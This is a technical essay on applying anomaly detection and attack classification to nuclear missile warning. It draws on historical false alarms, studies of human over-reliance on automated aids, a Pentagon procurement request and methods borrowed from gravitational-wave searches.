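An anomaly detector's response would have depended on how often its archive included similar reflections. The alignment occurs near the equinoxes and causes trouble only when there is high cloud in the right place. If this happens once a year on average, a one-year archive has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a single example might not be enough for the model to treat the next one as normal. The Soviet Union had the right kind of archive because it processed satellite data on the ground, which preserves a detailed record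 of the background, whereas American satellites of the time discarded most of their background data in orbit, as Forden and colleagues explain. A model trained on 15 years of such recordings would have been much less likely to raise this alarm.

Giving the model the Sun's angle as context would not have solved the problem in 1983, because the model would have had few tracks from similar conditions to compare with. But the system could have reported separately that the satellite had almost never observed the missile field with the Sun in that position, which is a reason to doubt the reading whatever its score.

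An attack classifier would have had the same gap in its peacetime class. If that class contained no bright reflections from missile fields, the closest match to a sudden bright spot over Malmstrom would have been a simulated launch. Movement might have distinguished the two, because a rocket climbs while a reflection stays on its cloud. But the Soviet software did report launches, so the reflections must have passed whatever movement test it applied.

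The number of launches matters even more for the classifier. Petrov's reasoning amounted to giving small attacks almost no weight in the simulated training data. A classifier trained only on massive attacks might have rejected five launches for the same reason. If its designers had added small attacks so that it would miss fewer novel attacks, it would have been more likely to raise a false alarm that night.

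The five warnings could also have misled either kind of model if it treated them as independent evidence. Suppose each reflection alone looked ten times as probable under an attack as in peacetime. Multiplying the five ratios gives 100,000. But a single alignment of the Sun can light up several clouds, so after one reflection, four more are not surprising, and the correct combined ratio might be little more than ten.

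### January 1995: a real rocket of an unfamiliar kind

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off northern Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket that NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar crews. President Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm, but Russia has never released official details of its response.

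Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of an American Trident, a submarine-launched missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. The burnt-out third stage coasted over the radar horizon, trailing the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage resembled a Trident's second stage in speed and altitude, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same point as a Trident would. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow. It could therefore have been a Trident sent to blind the radars with high-altitude nuclear explosions before a larger attack.

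An anomaly detector trained on launches would probably have flagged the rocket, because this type flew differently from the others that scientists often launched from that island. The flag would have been correct only in the sense that the event was unusual. Designers could have prevented it by giving the detector the launch notice as context, but the notice would have had to reach the software, and in 1995 it did not reach the people who needed it.

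An attack classifier's score would have depended on whether its designers had simulated a lone Trident on a blinding mission. If they had, the track would have closely matched the simulation in nearly everything the radars could measure. Even with a perfect simulation, the score could have been badly wrong, because the peacetime archive probably contained few or no tracks like this one. The model would therefore have estimated the density of such tracks in peacetime as close to zero and greatly overstated the likelihood ratio in favour of an attack.

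### Why the first two alarms were easier to reject

In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the supposed attack against sensors that should have detected it. Suppose satellites detect each missile with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. They would miss both of two missiles one time in 400, but the chance of missing all of 200 is practically zero unless the whole system has failed. Because the satellites were known to be working, the lack of detections was overwhelming evidence against a large attack, though it would have been much weaker evidence against a small one.

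A program that compared missile reports with direct sensor data could have shown within the first minute or so that both attacks were false, without any machine learning. Strategic Air Command adopted a manual version of this check after June 1980. Until then, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force at any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the force.

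In 1983 and 1995, the sensors had recorded something real, and the second sensor could not quickly establish whether it was an attack. In 1983, missiles from Montana would have taken several minutes to rise above the Soviet radars' horizon, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first. In 1995, Russia's satellites could show that no missiles had left the American silo fields, but they did not cover the oceans where Trident submarines might be. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

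More tracking had also resolved the American alarm over the Soviet test in March 1980. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the first estimate of where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes because trackers had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. A detector of either kind would have needed the same extra minutes of data to lower its score, and in a real submarine attack those minutes might be most of the warning time.

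## What each kind of alarm tells a warning officer

A warning officer, the person on duty who judges whether a sensor report is real and passes it on, has to supply details that an alarm alone does not give. SI 534-16, as Hayes quotes it, requires a notification to give command centres the "who, what, when, and where" of an event. An older directive on regional warning, U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), includes the script that crews read over a conference line. They state whether there was one launch or several, the nearest country to the launch point, the missile's heading in degrees, the areas at risk and the earliest time of impact. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the coastal Pave Paws radars supplied the type of object, its launch time and its predicted impact, and the operator added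 a judgement of how far to trust the report.

An anomaly score measures only how unusual an observation is, so the officer has to get everything else in the report from the track or from other people. In *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a study for the Pentagon, Turner (1969) argued that even a system that reliably detected an attack, but not whom it was aimed at, would be useful only for alerting people and corroborating other reports. An attack classifier can fill in every line of the report, but it does so even when its answers are wrong.

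### Two alerts for one missile

Suppose a Russian submarine in the Norwegian Sea launches one missile at 03:14:00 Zulu, the military name for Universal Time. It is an unannounced test, and the missile will come down in the mid-Atlantic. Ninety seconds after launch its engines are still burning, so nobody outside Russia knows where it will land. An anomaly detector trained on peacetime launches and an attack classifier receive the same track. The anomaly detector produces this alert:

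> Unusual launch. Track 0417, Norwegian Sea. Score 21.7, threshold 20.5. About one peacetime launch in 1,700 scores this high.

The classifier produces this one:

> Attack, score 0.97. Track 0417. One Russian submarine-launched missile, launched 03:14:00 from the Norwegian Sea. Target: eastern United States. Earliest impact: 03:36.

| What the officer must report | Anomaly alert | Classifier alert | What the officer can check |
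|---|---|---|---|
| Time and place of launch | Place only, copied from the track | Correct | Satellite readings |
| Type of missile | Nothing | Correct | Brightness curve, compared with recorded launches |
| Who launched it | Nothing | Correct | Intelligence on submarine movements |
| Where it is going | Nothing | Wrong | Heading now, speed at burnout, radar later |
| Whether it is an attack | Nothing | Wrong | No sensor measures this |

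With the anomaly alert, the officer knows that the launch is odd but not in what way. The sensible next steps are to open the track, look for a launch notice and check whether a second satellite has detected the same object. With the classifier alert, the officer can save time by checking specific statements immediately. But the easiest statements to check are also the most likely to be right, because real launches provide plenty of training data on launch times and missile types. An officer who confirms three correct lines may then trust the two wrong ones, even though those depend on simulated attacks.

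Attackers are especially hard to identify when they launch from submarines. Turner pointed out that a launch point on land often identifies the country responsible, but one in the open sea does not. If the designers simulated only Russian submarines in a given area of ocean, the classifier would label any missile launched there "Russian".

Assigning the wrong type also has its own consequences. Under Strategic Command's rules, it is a reporting error because, as Hayes quotes them, correct typing "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels".

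### Making an anomaly score more informative

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists the presentation of warning data among the things AI could improve. Designers can supplement an anomaly alert with each feature's contribution to the score, the most similar past events, and the value the model predicted.

Each feature's contribution is easy to calculate when the score is a sum. Suppose the detector measures how many standard deviations each of five independent features lies from its peacetime average, then adds the squares. The launch position is 3.5 standard deviations from average and contributes 12.25 of the total of 21.7, or 56%. The heading is 2.8 standard deviations from average and contributes 7.84, or 36%. The other three features together contribute 7%. The officer now knows that the launch is unusual in its position and heading but ordinary in its brightness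 and burn.

The contributions can mislead when features are correlated, and real features are rarely independent. Suppose brightness and speed have a correlation of 0.9 in peacetime, and a track is two standard deviations brighter than average but two standard deviations slower. Either value alone would score 4, which is unremarkable. Together they score 80, because bright tracks are almost always fast. A common way to divide the score is by *Shapley values*, which add the features in every possible order and average the increase that each one causes. Brightness and speed get 40 each. An officer who reads that as "far too bright and far too slow" will find two ordinary readings and may conclude that the model is broken. To avoid this, the display would have to show the pair together.

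An autoencoder compresses all its input features into the same few numbers, so one abnormal feature can spoil the reconstruction of normal ones. The largest reconstruction error may therefore be on a normal feature.

A list of the nearest past events is easier to understand. The software searches the archive for the launches with the most similar features and shows what each turned out to be. For the missile in the example, it might find four submarine tests and a space launch. But a peacetime archive contains no nuclear attacks, so the list would show none even if the missile were the first of an attack, and an officer could mistake that for evidence that the launch is not an attack. Showing the distance to each event helps, since a close match to a past test means more than a distant one. With many features, though, even the nearest event can be far away. If tracks have 20 independent features,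 two peacetime tracks picked at random are typically about six standard deviations apart.

The third addition shows the expected value beside the observed one, as in "Heading: expected 40°, give or take 44°; observed 278°." This is probably the most useful format for an officer, because someone can check it against the missile's track. It requires enough comparable launches. If the software shows the range from the lowest to the highest of n past values, the chance that the next ordinary value falls inside that range is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With four past launches from the same waters, the chance is only 60%, and it takes 39 to reach 95%. The display should therefore include the number of launches used to calculate each range.

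These additions help an officer decide whether an alert deserves attention, but none of them supplies the missing lines of the officer's report. Sometimes they show that the alert is a false alarm, as when the whole score comes from one satellite's faulty reading.

### Making a classifier's label easier to check

Designers can also break down a classifier's score by feature. The score of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of attack, and the natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.5. If the training data contained equal numbers of attacks and peacetime events, the contributions to that 3.5 might be +2.9 for the heading, +1.6 for the launch area, +0.9 for the lack of a launch notice and −1.9 because there is only one missile.

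A contribution of +2.9 means that such headings were about 18 times as common among the simulated attacks as in the peacetime recordings. That ratio depends partly on where the designers chose to aim the simulated missiles. If they had sent half as many in this direction, the contribution would have been 2.2 and the score 0.94. Even an accurate explanation of the model's output can therefore lead the officer to mistake an arbitrary choice in the simulation for a fact about missiles.

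Showing the most similar simulated scenario makes that choice visible. The display might read, "Closest match: single missile fired to blind radars before a larger attack." The officer can then watch for what else should happen if the scenario is correct. More launches should follow within minutes, and a missile bound for the American coast on a normal path has to be faster at burnout than one bound for the mid-Atlantic. The speed check can fail, because a test missile on an unusually high path may be just as fast. The bigger danger, which mirrors the one with past events, is that the closest simulated scenario is always an attack. A classifier has examples of both peacetime launches and simulated attacks, so its display can put the nearest of each side by side and show how closely each one matches.

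**Calibrated probabilities** are meant to give the officer a number to trust. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are positive. Many neural networks are overconfident, and a simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant chosen to minimize cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. If the constant is 2, the missile's log odds fall from 3.5 to 1.75 and its score falls from 0.97 to 0.85. But the held-out attacks also come from the simulator, so temperature scaling doesn't correct overconfidence caused by differences between simulated and real attacks. The score also needs to be adjusted for the rarity of real attacks, and an officer who sees "0.97" on a screen is unlikely to make that adjustment.

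An option to *abstain* lets the classifier leave a line blank. If a wrong entry does 20 times as much harm as a missing one, the classifier should fill in a line only when its best answer has a probability of at least 95%. In the example, it might print "submarine-launched missile" because that answer has a probability of 98%, but "target undetermined" because its best answer for the target has a probability of only 60%. Crews already work this way, since Strategic Command's script lets them give the heading as a range, and a station that has detected nothing answers "Nothing to report" when the missile warning centre polls it.

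Letting the classifier withhold a label when its confidence is low does not help if it gives a wrong label with high confidence, as it can for a track unlike any of its training examples. It also fails if missing labels become common in a crisis, when officers most need answers. Crews would need a rule for what a missing label means, since some might read it as reassurance and others as a sign of something new and dangerous.

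### How people respond to alerts

No published experiment seems to have tested missile warning officers with either kind of alert. The claim that officers would trust a learned system too much rests mainly on argument. Falcone and colleagues reason that an operator who reads radar data judges whether a missile is there, while one who sees only an algorithm's output has less information to judge with. Attacks are so rare that the system is nearly always right when it reports no attack, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

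Experiments on other tasks support part of this argument. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues asked volunteers to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they sometimes followed its wrong advice even though other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. In 2024 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a military identification task. How much people relied on advice depended partly on whether the researchers had described its source as highly competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, and those with a little experience were the most likely to trust it too much.

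Explanations do not reliably protect against such errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Their participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions, tasks very different from a warning officer's work. The AI also recommended answers, so the results apply more to a classifier's labels than to an anomaly score. Whether showing officers expected and observed values helps them dismiss harmless anomalies is still unknown, but designers could test this cheaply with real crews and recorded launches.

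Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If officers did the same, they would respond to only about 1% of alerts when 1% were true.

Both problems could occur in the same warning centre. Crews that sort thousands of false tracks a month have good reason to become sceptical of low-level alerts. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million tracks, a false attack alert would appear about once in 13 years, so most officers would never see one on duty. They would know attack alerts mainly from exercises, in which an alert normally means an attack. In *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile, missile warning officer Captain Olivia Lane said that crews train for the most difficult circumstances "rather than the days we hope for". This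 prepares crews well for war but gives them little practice in doubting a high-confidence attack label. Exercises could include false alerts from the classifier, with a plausible target and impact time.

Warning officers would still need judgement even if they had rehearsed checklists. After the false alerts of 1980, Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had handled erroneous data well could also have handled a real attack that began with such data. They doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario.

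### Three minutes and the raw data

Falcone and colleagues' article describes a fictional officer, Technical Sergeant Nichols, who used to resolve doubtful warnings by checking the sensor's settings and raw output. Because of modernisation, he can no longer access the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate and report the alert.

The closest real figure for how long warning teams have to assess an alarm is about three minutes, from the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). An infrared satellite detects a Russian missile one minute after launch, and by the fourth minute the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America. Ground radars detect the missile only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so the teams must rely on infrared evidence alone. If they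 report medium or high confidence, staff notify the President and begin to assemble advisers before any radar can confirm the attack.

Blair's timeline is an analyst's account, and the official standards are secret. SI 534-16 refers to ten measures of effectiveness, but they are redacted in the released copy. Hayes says they include the delay between a sensor's detection and the report, and the time needed to obtain a second kind of sensor data.

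In the Norwegian Sea example, an alert 90 seconds after launch leaves two and a half minutes before the four-minute deadline. An officer could use that time to look at a single track, whose few readings would fit on one small graph beside those of past launches. Ayre describes a crew under Lane that tracked and reported nearly 200 Iranian missiles in October 2024 and cut its processing time by more than 38%. But no crew could inspect every brightness curve in a barrage that size, so the software would have to pick out the few tracks whose explanations looked doubtful.

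American command posts have long had access to the underlying data. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts. Duty officers therefore had two separately computed displays for a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. They received data from the other radars only after NORAD had processed it. A learned model that replaced both displays with a single assessment would remove the comparison that exposed that year's false alarms.

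The comparison can also lose its value while remaining part of the procedure. Under Strategic Command's 2004 procedure, the warning centre polls the other stations after the first report, and each one either concurs or reads out only the lines on which it differs. If every station runs the same classifier on the same satellite data, they will all concur, and their agreement will add almost no information.

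### What the Pentagon is asking for

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose software that combines sensor feeds and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, covers such threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) links it to missile-defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors.

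DIU wants "confidence-scored alerts", easy-to-read displays, and outputs with "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from. New data must reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. Five seconds is about 3% of the three minutes in Blair's timeline, so computing would take little of an officer's time. Reading and checking the alert would take much more, and DIU sets no standard for either.

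DIU's requirements partly favour a classifier, because they include attributing events to particular actors and weapons, and DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data as an advantage. But the software must also store several years of searchable data, which a display of the nearest past events would need. DIU does not define transparent reasoning, so a list of feature contributions might qualify even if no officer could use it in time. It also does not always require an officer, since the alerts may support analysts who approve each step, people who supervise, or fully automated workflows.

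The request also does not specify what a confidence score should measure. Companies must document their models and test data for government evaluators. DIU will give credit for validation against representative test cases, but nobody can show that a test case is representative of a nuclear attack.

### What a confidence score can mean

Turner pointed out in 1969 that people can learn during lesser crises how reliable warning based on intelligence and political signs is, because events soon show whether a forecast was right. But systems that detect missiles in flight get only limited tests, chiefly other countries' test launches and planned trials, and engineers have to infer from these how the systems would perform in an attack.

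Different parts of an alert can therefore carry very different kinds of confidence. Designers can calibrate "this is a real missile" against thousands of recorded launches, and "this is a submarine-launched missile" against recorded tests of the types that have flown. They can check predicted impact areas against test missiles whose landing points are known. Within the limits of the archive, they can also test an anomaly detector's estimate that one peacetime launch in 1,700 scores this high. They have no records against which to test "this is an attack". A single score of 0.97 for the whole alert would hide these differences, so a display should give each line its own figure and mark those that rest only on simulation.

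A likelihood ratio is better for the attack line than a probability, because a probability has an assumed prior built into it. Evidence that is 10,000 times as probable under a simulated attack as in peacetime gives a probability of 0.1% if the prior is one in ten million, but 91% if it is one in 1,000. People with intelligence about the crisis should judge the prior, and a warning crew shouldn't have to accept one that a software company set years earlier.

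The ratio still depends on the simulator. Designers could train classifiers on attacks simulated by several independent teams and show the officer the range of ratios. If the ratios for one track ran from 30 to 30,000, the officer would know that the result depended heavily on whose idea of an attack was correct. Close agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked, because the teams might share the same mistaken assumptions.

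Blair's three levels also require someone to decide which outputs count as medium confidence. That boundary matters more than the number on the screen because it determines whether staff notify the President. Setting it requires weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a late warning, and the stakes are unusually high on both sides. The President can transmit a launch order within minutes and, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, cannot countermand it if the warning proves false.

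## Combining the two approaches

An anomaly detector misses many of the attacks that designers have simulated, and a classifier trained on those simulations misses most other attacks. Designers can use both approaches to train a single model, or train two models and decide how to combine their alarms.

### Mixing random points into the attack class

Lau and colleagues train one classifier on normal data, known anomalies and random points scattered evenly over the range of possible measurements. The known anomalies and the random points get the same label. If known anomalies make up a share s of that class, its density is

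h2(x) = s × h_known(x) + (1 − s),

with the features scaled so that an even spread has density 1. Setting s to 1 gives an attack classifier, and setting it to 0 gives an anomaly detector.

The second term helps in regions where the classifier would miss anomalies. Because h2 never falls below 1 − s, the ratio h1/h2 never exceeds h1/(1 − s). With s at one half, this limit is twice the peacetime density, so an observation that is rare enough in peacetime raises an alarm even if it doesn't resemble the known anomalies. A pure classifier has no such limit, which is why it could rate an extremely dim track as overwhelmingly normal.

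In the one-feature example, suppose the attack class is half simulated attacks centred on +4 and half points spread evenly between −10 and +10. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the best test raises an alarm for values above 3.13 or below −3.68. It detects 81% of the simulated attacks, one percentage point less than the pure classifier. It also detects 63% of attacks centred on −4, which the pure classifier almost never detects.

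With 20 features, the same calculation gives a much worse result. Random points spread between −10 and +10 in every feature are so sparse that they can trigger an alarm only for tracks at least about 9.6 standard deviations from the centre. A novel attack that shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations typically lies about 6 from the centre, so the exact test would detect 0.1% of such attacks, the same as the pure classifier.

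Trained networks do not compute exact densities, and in practice they do better than this. Lau and colleagues tested the method on network traffic, two sets of medical records, photographs of manufactured objects, and harmful text. Random points improved a plain classifier on 19 of the 24 kinds of anomaly that were absent from training. By the team's count, they also improved it on 5 of the 7 kinds that were present. The photographs had the most features of any benchmark, at 1,024 each, and showed the most improvements. One likely explanation is that a network's output changes smoothly, so each random point influences a large region around it.

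The table shows how the number of random points affected the results on network traffic, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Privilege escalation was the only kind of attack in the classifier's training data.

| Random points per real example | Denial of service (unseen) | Probing (unseen) | Remote access (unseen) | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
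| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.553 | 0.298 |
| Guessing | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |

Adding just one random point per thousand real examples raised detection of two kinds of unseen attack from below chance to well above it. Adding more helped little further and steadily weakened detection of the known attack. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier method used 30 to 60 random points for every normal example, but on this benchmark even 20 was too many.

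Remote-access attacks still scored poorly, never above 0.633, and on heart-rhythm records the random points lowered the score from 0.854 to 0.846. The known anomalies in these tests were real, whereas a missile classifier would train on simulated attacks, so its results on real attacks of a "known" kind could be worse than those in the last column.

Lau and colleagues also prove that the classifier's error approaches the lowest achievable value as the data grow. The smallest of the three sets (normal examples, known anomalies and random points) determines the rate, so they recommend using as many random points as real examples. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With 20 features, halving the bound on the excess error takes nearly 3,000 times as much data when both of the theorem's parameters, which describe how well behaved the data are, equal 1.

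Two earlier methods also gave a detector examples to contrast with normal data. Deep SAD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues published in 2020, extends Deep SVDD by pushing known anomalies away from the centre. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the other method, outlier exposure, for deep networks in 2019. When Lau and colleagues added random points to Deep SAD, it improved on only 9 of the 24 unseen kinds of anomaly.

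### Fitting a family of simulated signals

Designers who know roughly what an attack would look like, but not its details, can simulate a family of possible attacks and use incoming data to work out which member fits best. *Incorporating Physical Priors into Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Cheng, Singh and Nachman, 2024) introduces such a method for particle physics, called Prior-Assisted Weak Supervision (PAWS).

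Their signal is a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones. Three of its properties are unknown: the masses of the two lighter particles and how often one of them breaks up into three parts instead of two. The physicists first train a network on simulated collisions covering many combinations of masses. The network receives the masses as extra inputs, so it acts as a different classifier for each combination. They then freeze the network and use it to compare the data being examined with a sample of pure background. The computer adjusts only the three unknown properties and the share of signal in the data until the classifier separates the two samples as well as it can.

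Earlier methods trained an entire network in the second step, so it could fit chance patterns. On a standard set of simulated collisions, PAWS could find signals more than ten times rarer than such a method could. Adding ten features of pure noise made the older method about ten times less sensitive but did not affect PAWS, because its frozen network ignored them. PAWS performed as well as a classifier trained on exactly the right masses when at least about one collision in a thousand was signal.

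The gain depends on the true signal belonging to the simulated family. PAWS did badly on masses outside its training range, although such collisions also differ in other ways. The test also assumed a perfect background sample. The two 2026 studies that withheld whole families of signals from training, both co-written by Nachman, use methods that do not require the true signal to belong to a simulated family.

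A missile-warning version could fit the missiles' burn time, the number of launch sites and the country under attack. It would need several tracks to estimate these, but the background would be less of a problem than in physics. With 78,000 harmless tracks a year, only one or two appear in an average ten minutes, so a salvo of ten missiles in that time would make up most of the tracks. Defining the family of attacks would be harder, because attack plans, unlike burn times, have no natural limits.

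### Two detectors with one false-alarm budget

A warning centre could also run an anomaly detector and an attack classifier separately and raise an alarm when either one does. To keep the total false-alarm rate at one in 1,000 harmless tracks, the centre would allow each model half that rate, or one in 2,000. In the 20-feature example, this raises the classifier's threshold from 3.09 to 3.29 and the anomaly detector's from 45.3 to 47.5.

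If a warning requires both models to flag a track, their thresholds can be much lower, because few harmless tracks exceed both. Each model could flag about 1.5% of harmless tracks, with both flagging only 0.1%. If their errors were independent, each could flag 3.2% for the same result, but the errors are correlated because the anomaly detector's score includes the feature that the classifier monitors.

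The table compares the designs at the same total false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The simulated attack shifts the classifier's feature by 4, and the novel attack shifts one of the other 19 features by the same amount.

| Design | Attack as simulated | Novel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack classifier alone | 82% | 0.1% |
| Anomaly detector alone | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Either can raise the alarm | 76% | 13% |
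| Both must agree | 46% | 1% |

Letting either model raise the alarm lowers detection of the simulated attack by six percentage points compared with the classifier alone, but increases detection of the novel attack from almost nothing to 13%. The budget does not have to be split equally. If the classifier gets 90% of it, the system detects 81% of simulated attacks and 7% of novel ones.

Requiring both models to agree gives worse results in both columns. The classifier flags only 1.5% of novel attacks, the same share as for harmless tracks, so the pair cannot detect more than that, however good the anomaly detector is. This problem arises when one of the two models recognises only simulated attacks. Dual phenomenology avoids it because infrared sensors and radar can both detect a missile that nobody simulated.

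Running the models in sequence can fail in a similar way. Lau and colleagues tested nine such designs, and all of them did about as well as guessing. In each design, an anomaly detector first picked out the data that resembled the training classes, and a classifier then separated normal data from known anomalies.

### How gravitational-wave astronomers run both

Gravitational-wave astronomers run template searches and burst searches on the same recordings. Burst searches look for any short signal that appears consistently in more than one detector. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025) reports a burst search of 126 days of data from the two American detectors, recorded between May 2023 and January 2024.

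Their software first finds moments when both detectors record excess energy that could have a common source. Most of these are noise, so machine-learning models rank them. The models train on real background and on artificial bursts that vary widely in duration, frequency and bandwidth. Their inputs include measures of how well the two detectors agree but exclude features that depend directly on the shape of an expected signal. One version fits a Gaussian mixture to the background and a second mixture to the artificial bursts, then ranks each candidate by the log-likelihood ratio. The equivalent in missile warning is an attack classifier trained on simulated attacks that are deliberately kept general.

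The team measured false-alarm rates on time-shifted recordings. One analysis obtained about 500 years of background from every roughly nine days of data. Where a low-frequency and a high-frequency analysis overlapped, the team doubled each candidate's false-alarm rate, which is equivalent to allowing each analysis half of the total false-alarm rate.

The results also show that the false alarms of different methods overlap little. After removing known mergers, the team counted 316 candidates to which at least one of three low-frequency analyses assigned a false-alarm rate below one a day. Most were probably noise, and only 10 appeared in all three analyses. The three lists had 372 entries in total, so counting an alarm from any of the three gave 85% as many alarms as adding their separate counts. Several models run on the same missile data would therefore probably produce almost as many false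 alarms as the sum of their separate counts.

Two analyses could flag the same event but assign it very different false-alarm rates. For the strongest remaining candidate, from 30 August 2023, the rate was one every 1.75 years in one analysis and about 17 a year in another, while the third analysis did not find it. The candidate was too weak to count as a detection, and the search found no significant signal other than mergers.

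Burst searches can find mergers without using templates. *MADGRAV* (Inguglia, Haigh et al., 2026) counts 120 burst-search detections among the 269 confident events in the catalogues for the period it covers. But mergers are a known kind of signal, so this count does not measure how well a burst search would detect something that theorists had not predicted.

### Anomaly detectors that needed simulated signals

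Burst searches use artificial signals from the start, but an autoencoder can train on noise alone. Inguglia, Haigh and colleagues (2025) tested one on simulated data for a planned European observatory in *Towards an anomaly detection pipeline for gravitational waves at the Einstein Telescope*. They trained it on images that each covered two seconds of noise. With a strict threshold on its reconstruction error, it found 23% of the mergers that involved or produced a black hole of more than about 100 solar masses.

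They then added simulated mergers to the training data and trained the network to minimise

E_noise + max(0, m − (E_signal − E_noise)).

Here E_noise is the average reconstruction error on pure noise, E_signal is the error on noise that contains a merger, and m is the gap the designers want between the two. The second term is zero once the gap reaches m, so widening it further has no benefit. After this change, which the team calls weak supervision, the network found all the heavy mergers at an estimated 4.5 false alarms a year.

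That estimate covers only random noise in a single detector and leaves out *glitches*, the brief disturbances that make real recordings difficult to analyse. At 4.5 false alarms a year, the month of data would contain less than half of one on average, so the team extrapolated with the peaks-over-threshold method. They calculate that requiring two independent detectors to agree would reduce the rate to about one false alarm in 770,000 years, but a single disturbance affecting both detectors would invalidate that figure. The network also had a limited ability to generalise. It found nearly all mergers down to about 50 solar masses but almost none below 20, possibly because lighter mergers produce signals longer than the two-second images.

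In September 2026 the team reported results from running MADGRAV on real recordings. It begins with a similar autoencoder, which scores one-second windows from each of the two American detectors. Windows with a high combined score go to a second stage, which calculates a likelihood ratio from seven features, including how well the detectors agree. Further networks then reject glitches. In 443 days of data, MADGRAV found 47 mergers at a false-alarm rate below one a year. All 47 were already in the catalogues, and the burst search had detected 44 of them.

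Simulated signals made an even bigger difference here. The autoencoder flagged at most 3 of 136 catalogued mergers after training on noise alone, and 83 after further training with simulated mergers, at a matched false-alarm rate. A missile detector that relied this heavily on simulated attacks would need the same tests on withheld attack families as a classifier, even if its makers called it an anomaly detector.

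MADGRAV also missed 92 fairly strong mergers. Of these, 62 never passed the autoencoder stage and 24 fell short in the ranking. One of the others was GW190521, a merger of very heavy black holes whose signal lasted only about four cycles in the detectors' sensitive range. Burst searches were important in its discovery, and MADGRAV's autoencoder flagged it too, but the later stages gave it a false-alarm rate of 2.4 a year, too high for it to count as a detection. Requiring several stages to agree had removed the kind of unusual signal the first stage was meant to catch.

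The team also found that its original counting method had understated the false-alarm rate by a factor of 1.4 to 5.6, depending on the observing run. One reason was that the method ranked each candidate by the better of two scores, which nearly doubled the number of false alarms. Two independent scores would cause about the same increase.

### Agreement between sensors as the training signal

Ratner (2026), in *Template-free search for gravitational wave events using coincident anomaly detection*, uses agreement between detectors to train neural networks as well as to check their alarms. Two small networks each receive data from a different American detector, and training rewards them when their outputs agree more often than they would by chance. The detectors are 3,000 kilometres apart and their local noise is independent, so the outputs can agree this often only if the networks respond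 to something that both detectors record. The method needs no labels, no templates and no recordings known to be free of signals.

The reward combines the correlation between the two networks' outputs, which is high when they agree closely, with their covariance, which also rises when the networks find more events. Ratner trained the networks on 100 simulated signals hidden among 50,000 short windows of real noise, and counted a detection only when both networks scored above a threshold. Ratner's abstract gives a detection rate of up to 0.91 at one false alarm a year, while the detailed results give 0.88 for mergers and 0.86 for generic bursts. A network of the same type trained with labels had a detection rate of 0.83 for bursts. With only 50 training signals, the unlabelled method's rate for bursts fell to 0.53.

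These figures come from favourable conditions. The data contained no glitches, and the 50,000 test windows of background total only about 42 minutes. Ratner therefore calculated the yearly false-alarm rate by assuming that the two networks' errors were independent. In real use, a preliminary filter would have to discard almost all the quiet data, because the networks cannot learn from signals that are too rare. A filter that kept the most misleading noise would lower the detection rate for bursts from 0.86 to 0.81, even with an extra check that both networks had responded to similar frequencies.

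No test results show whether infrared sensors and radars could train each other in this way, so the question can only be judged by reasoning. The method requires two streams of data that are unrelated in normal times and that both record the event of interest. Most infrared false tracks have no radar counterpart, so the first condition largely holds. The second is harder to meet because the sensors observe different phases of flight. A gravitational wave reaches both detectors within about 10 milliseconds of each other, but a radar may not detect an intercontinental missile until several minutes after its engines have stopped. Software would have to predict from the infrared track when and where the missile should appear on radar, and each wrong prediction would register as disagreement between the sensors. Many regional missiles never enter an early-warning radar's view, so training could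 teach the infrared network to ignore them.

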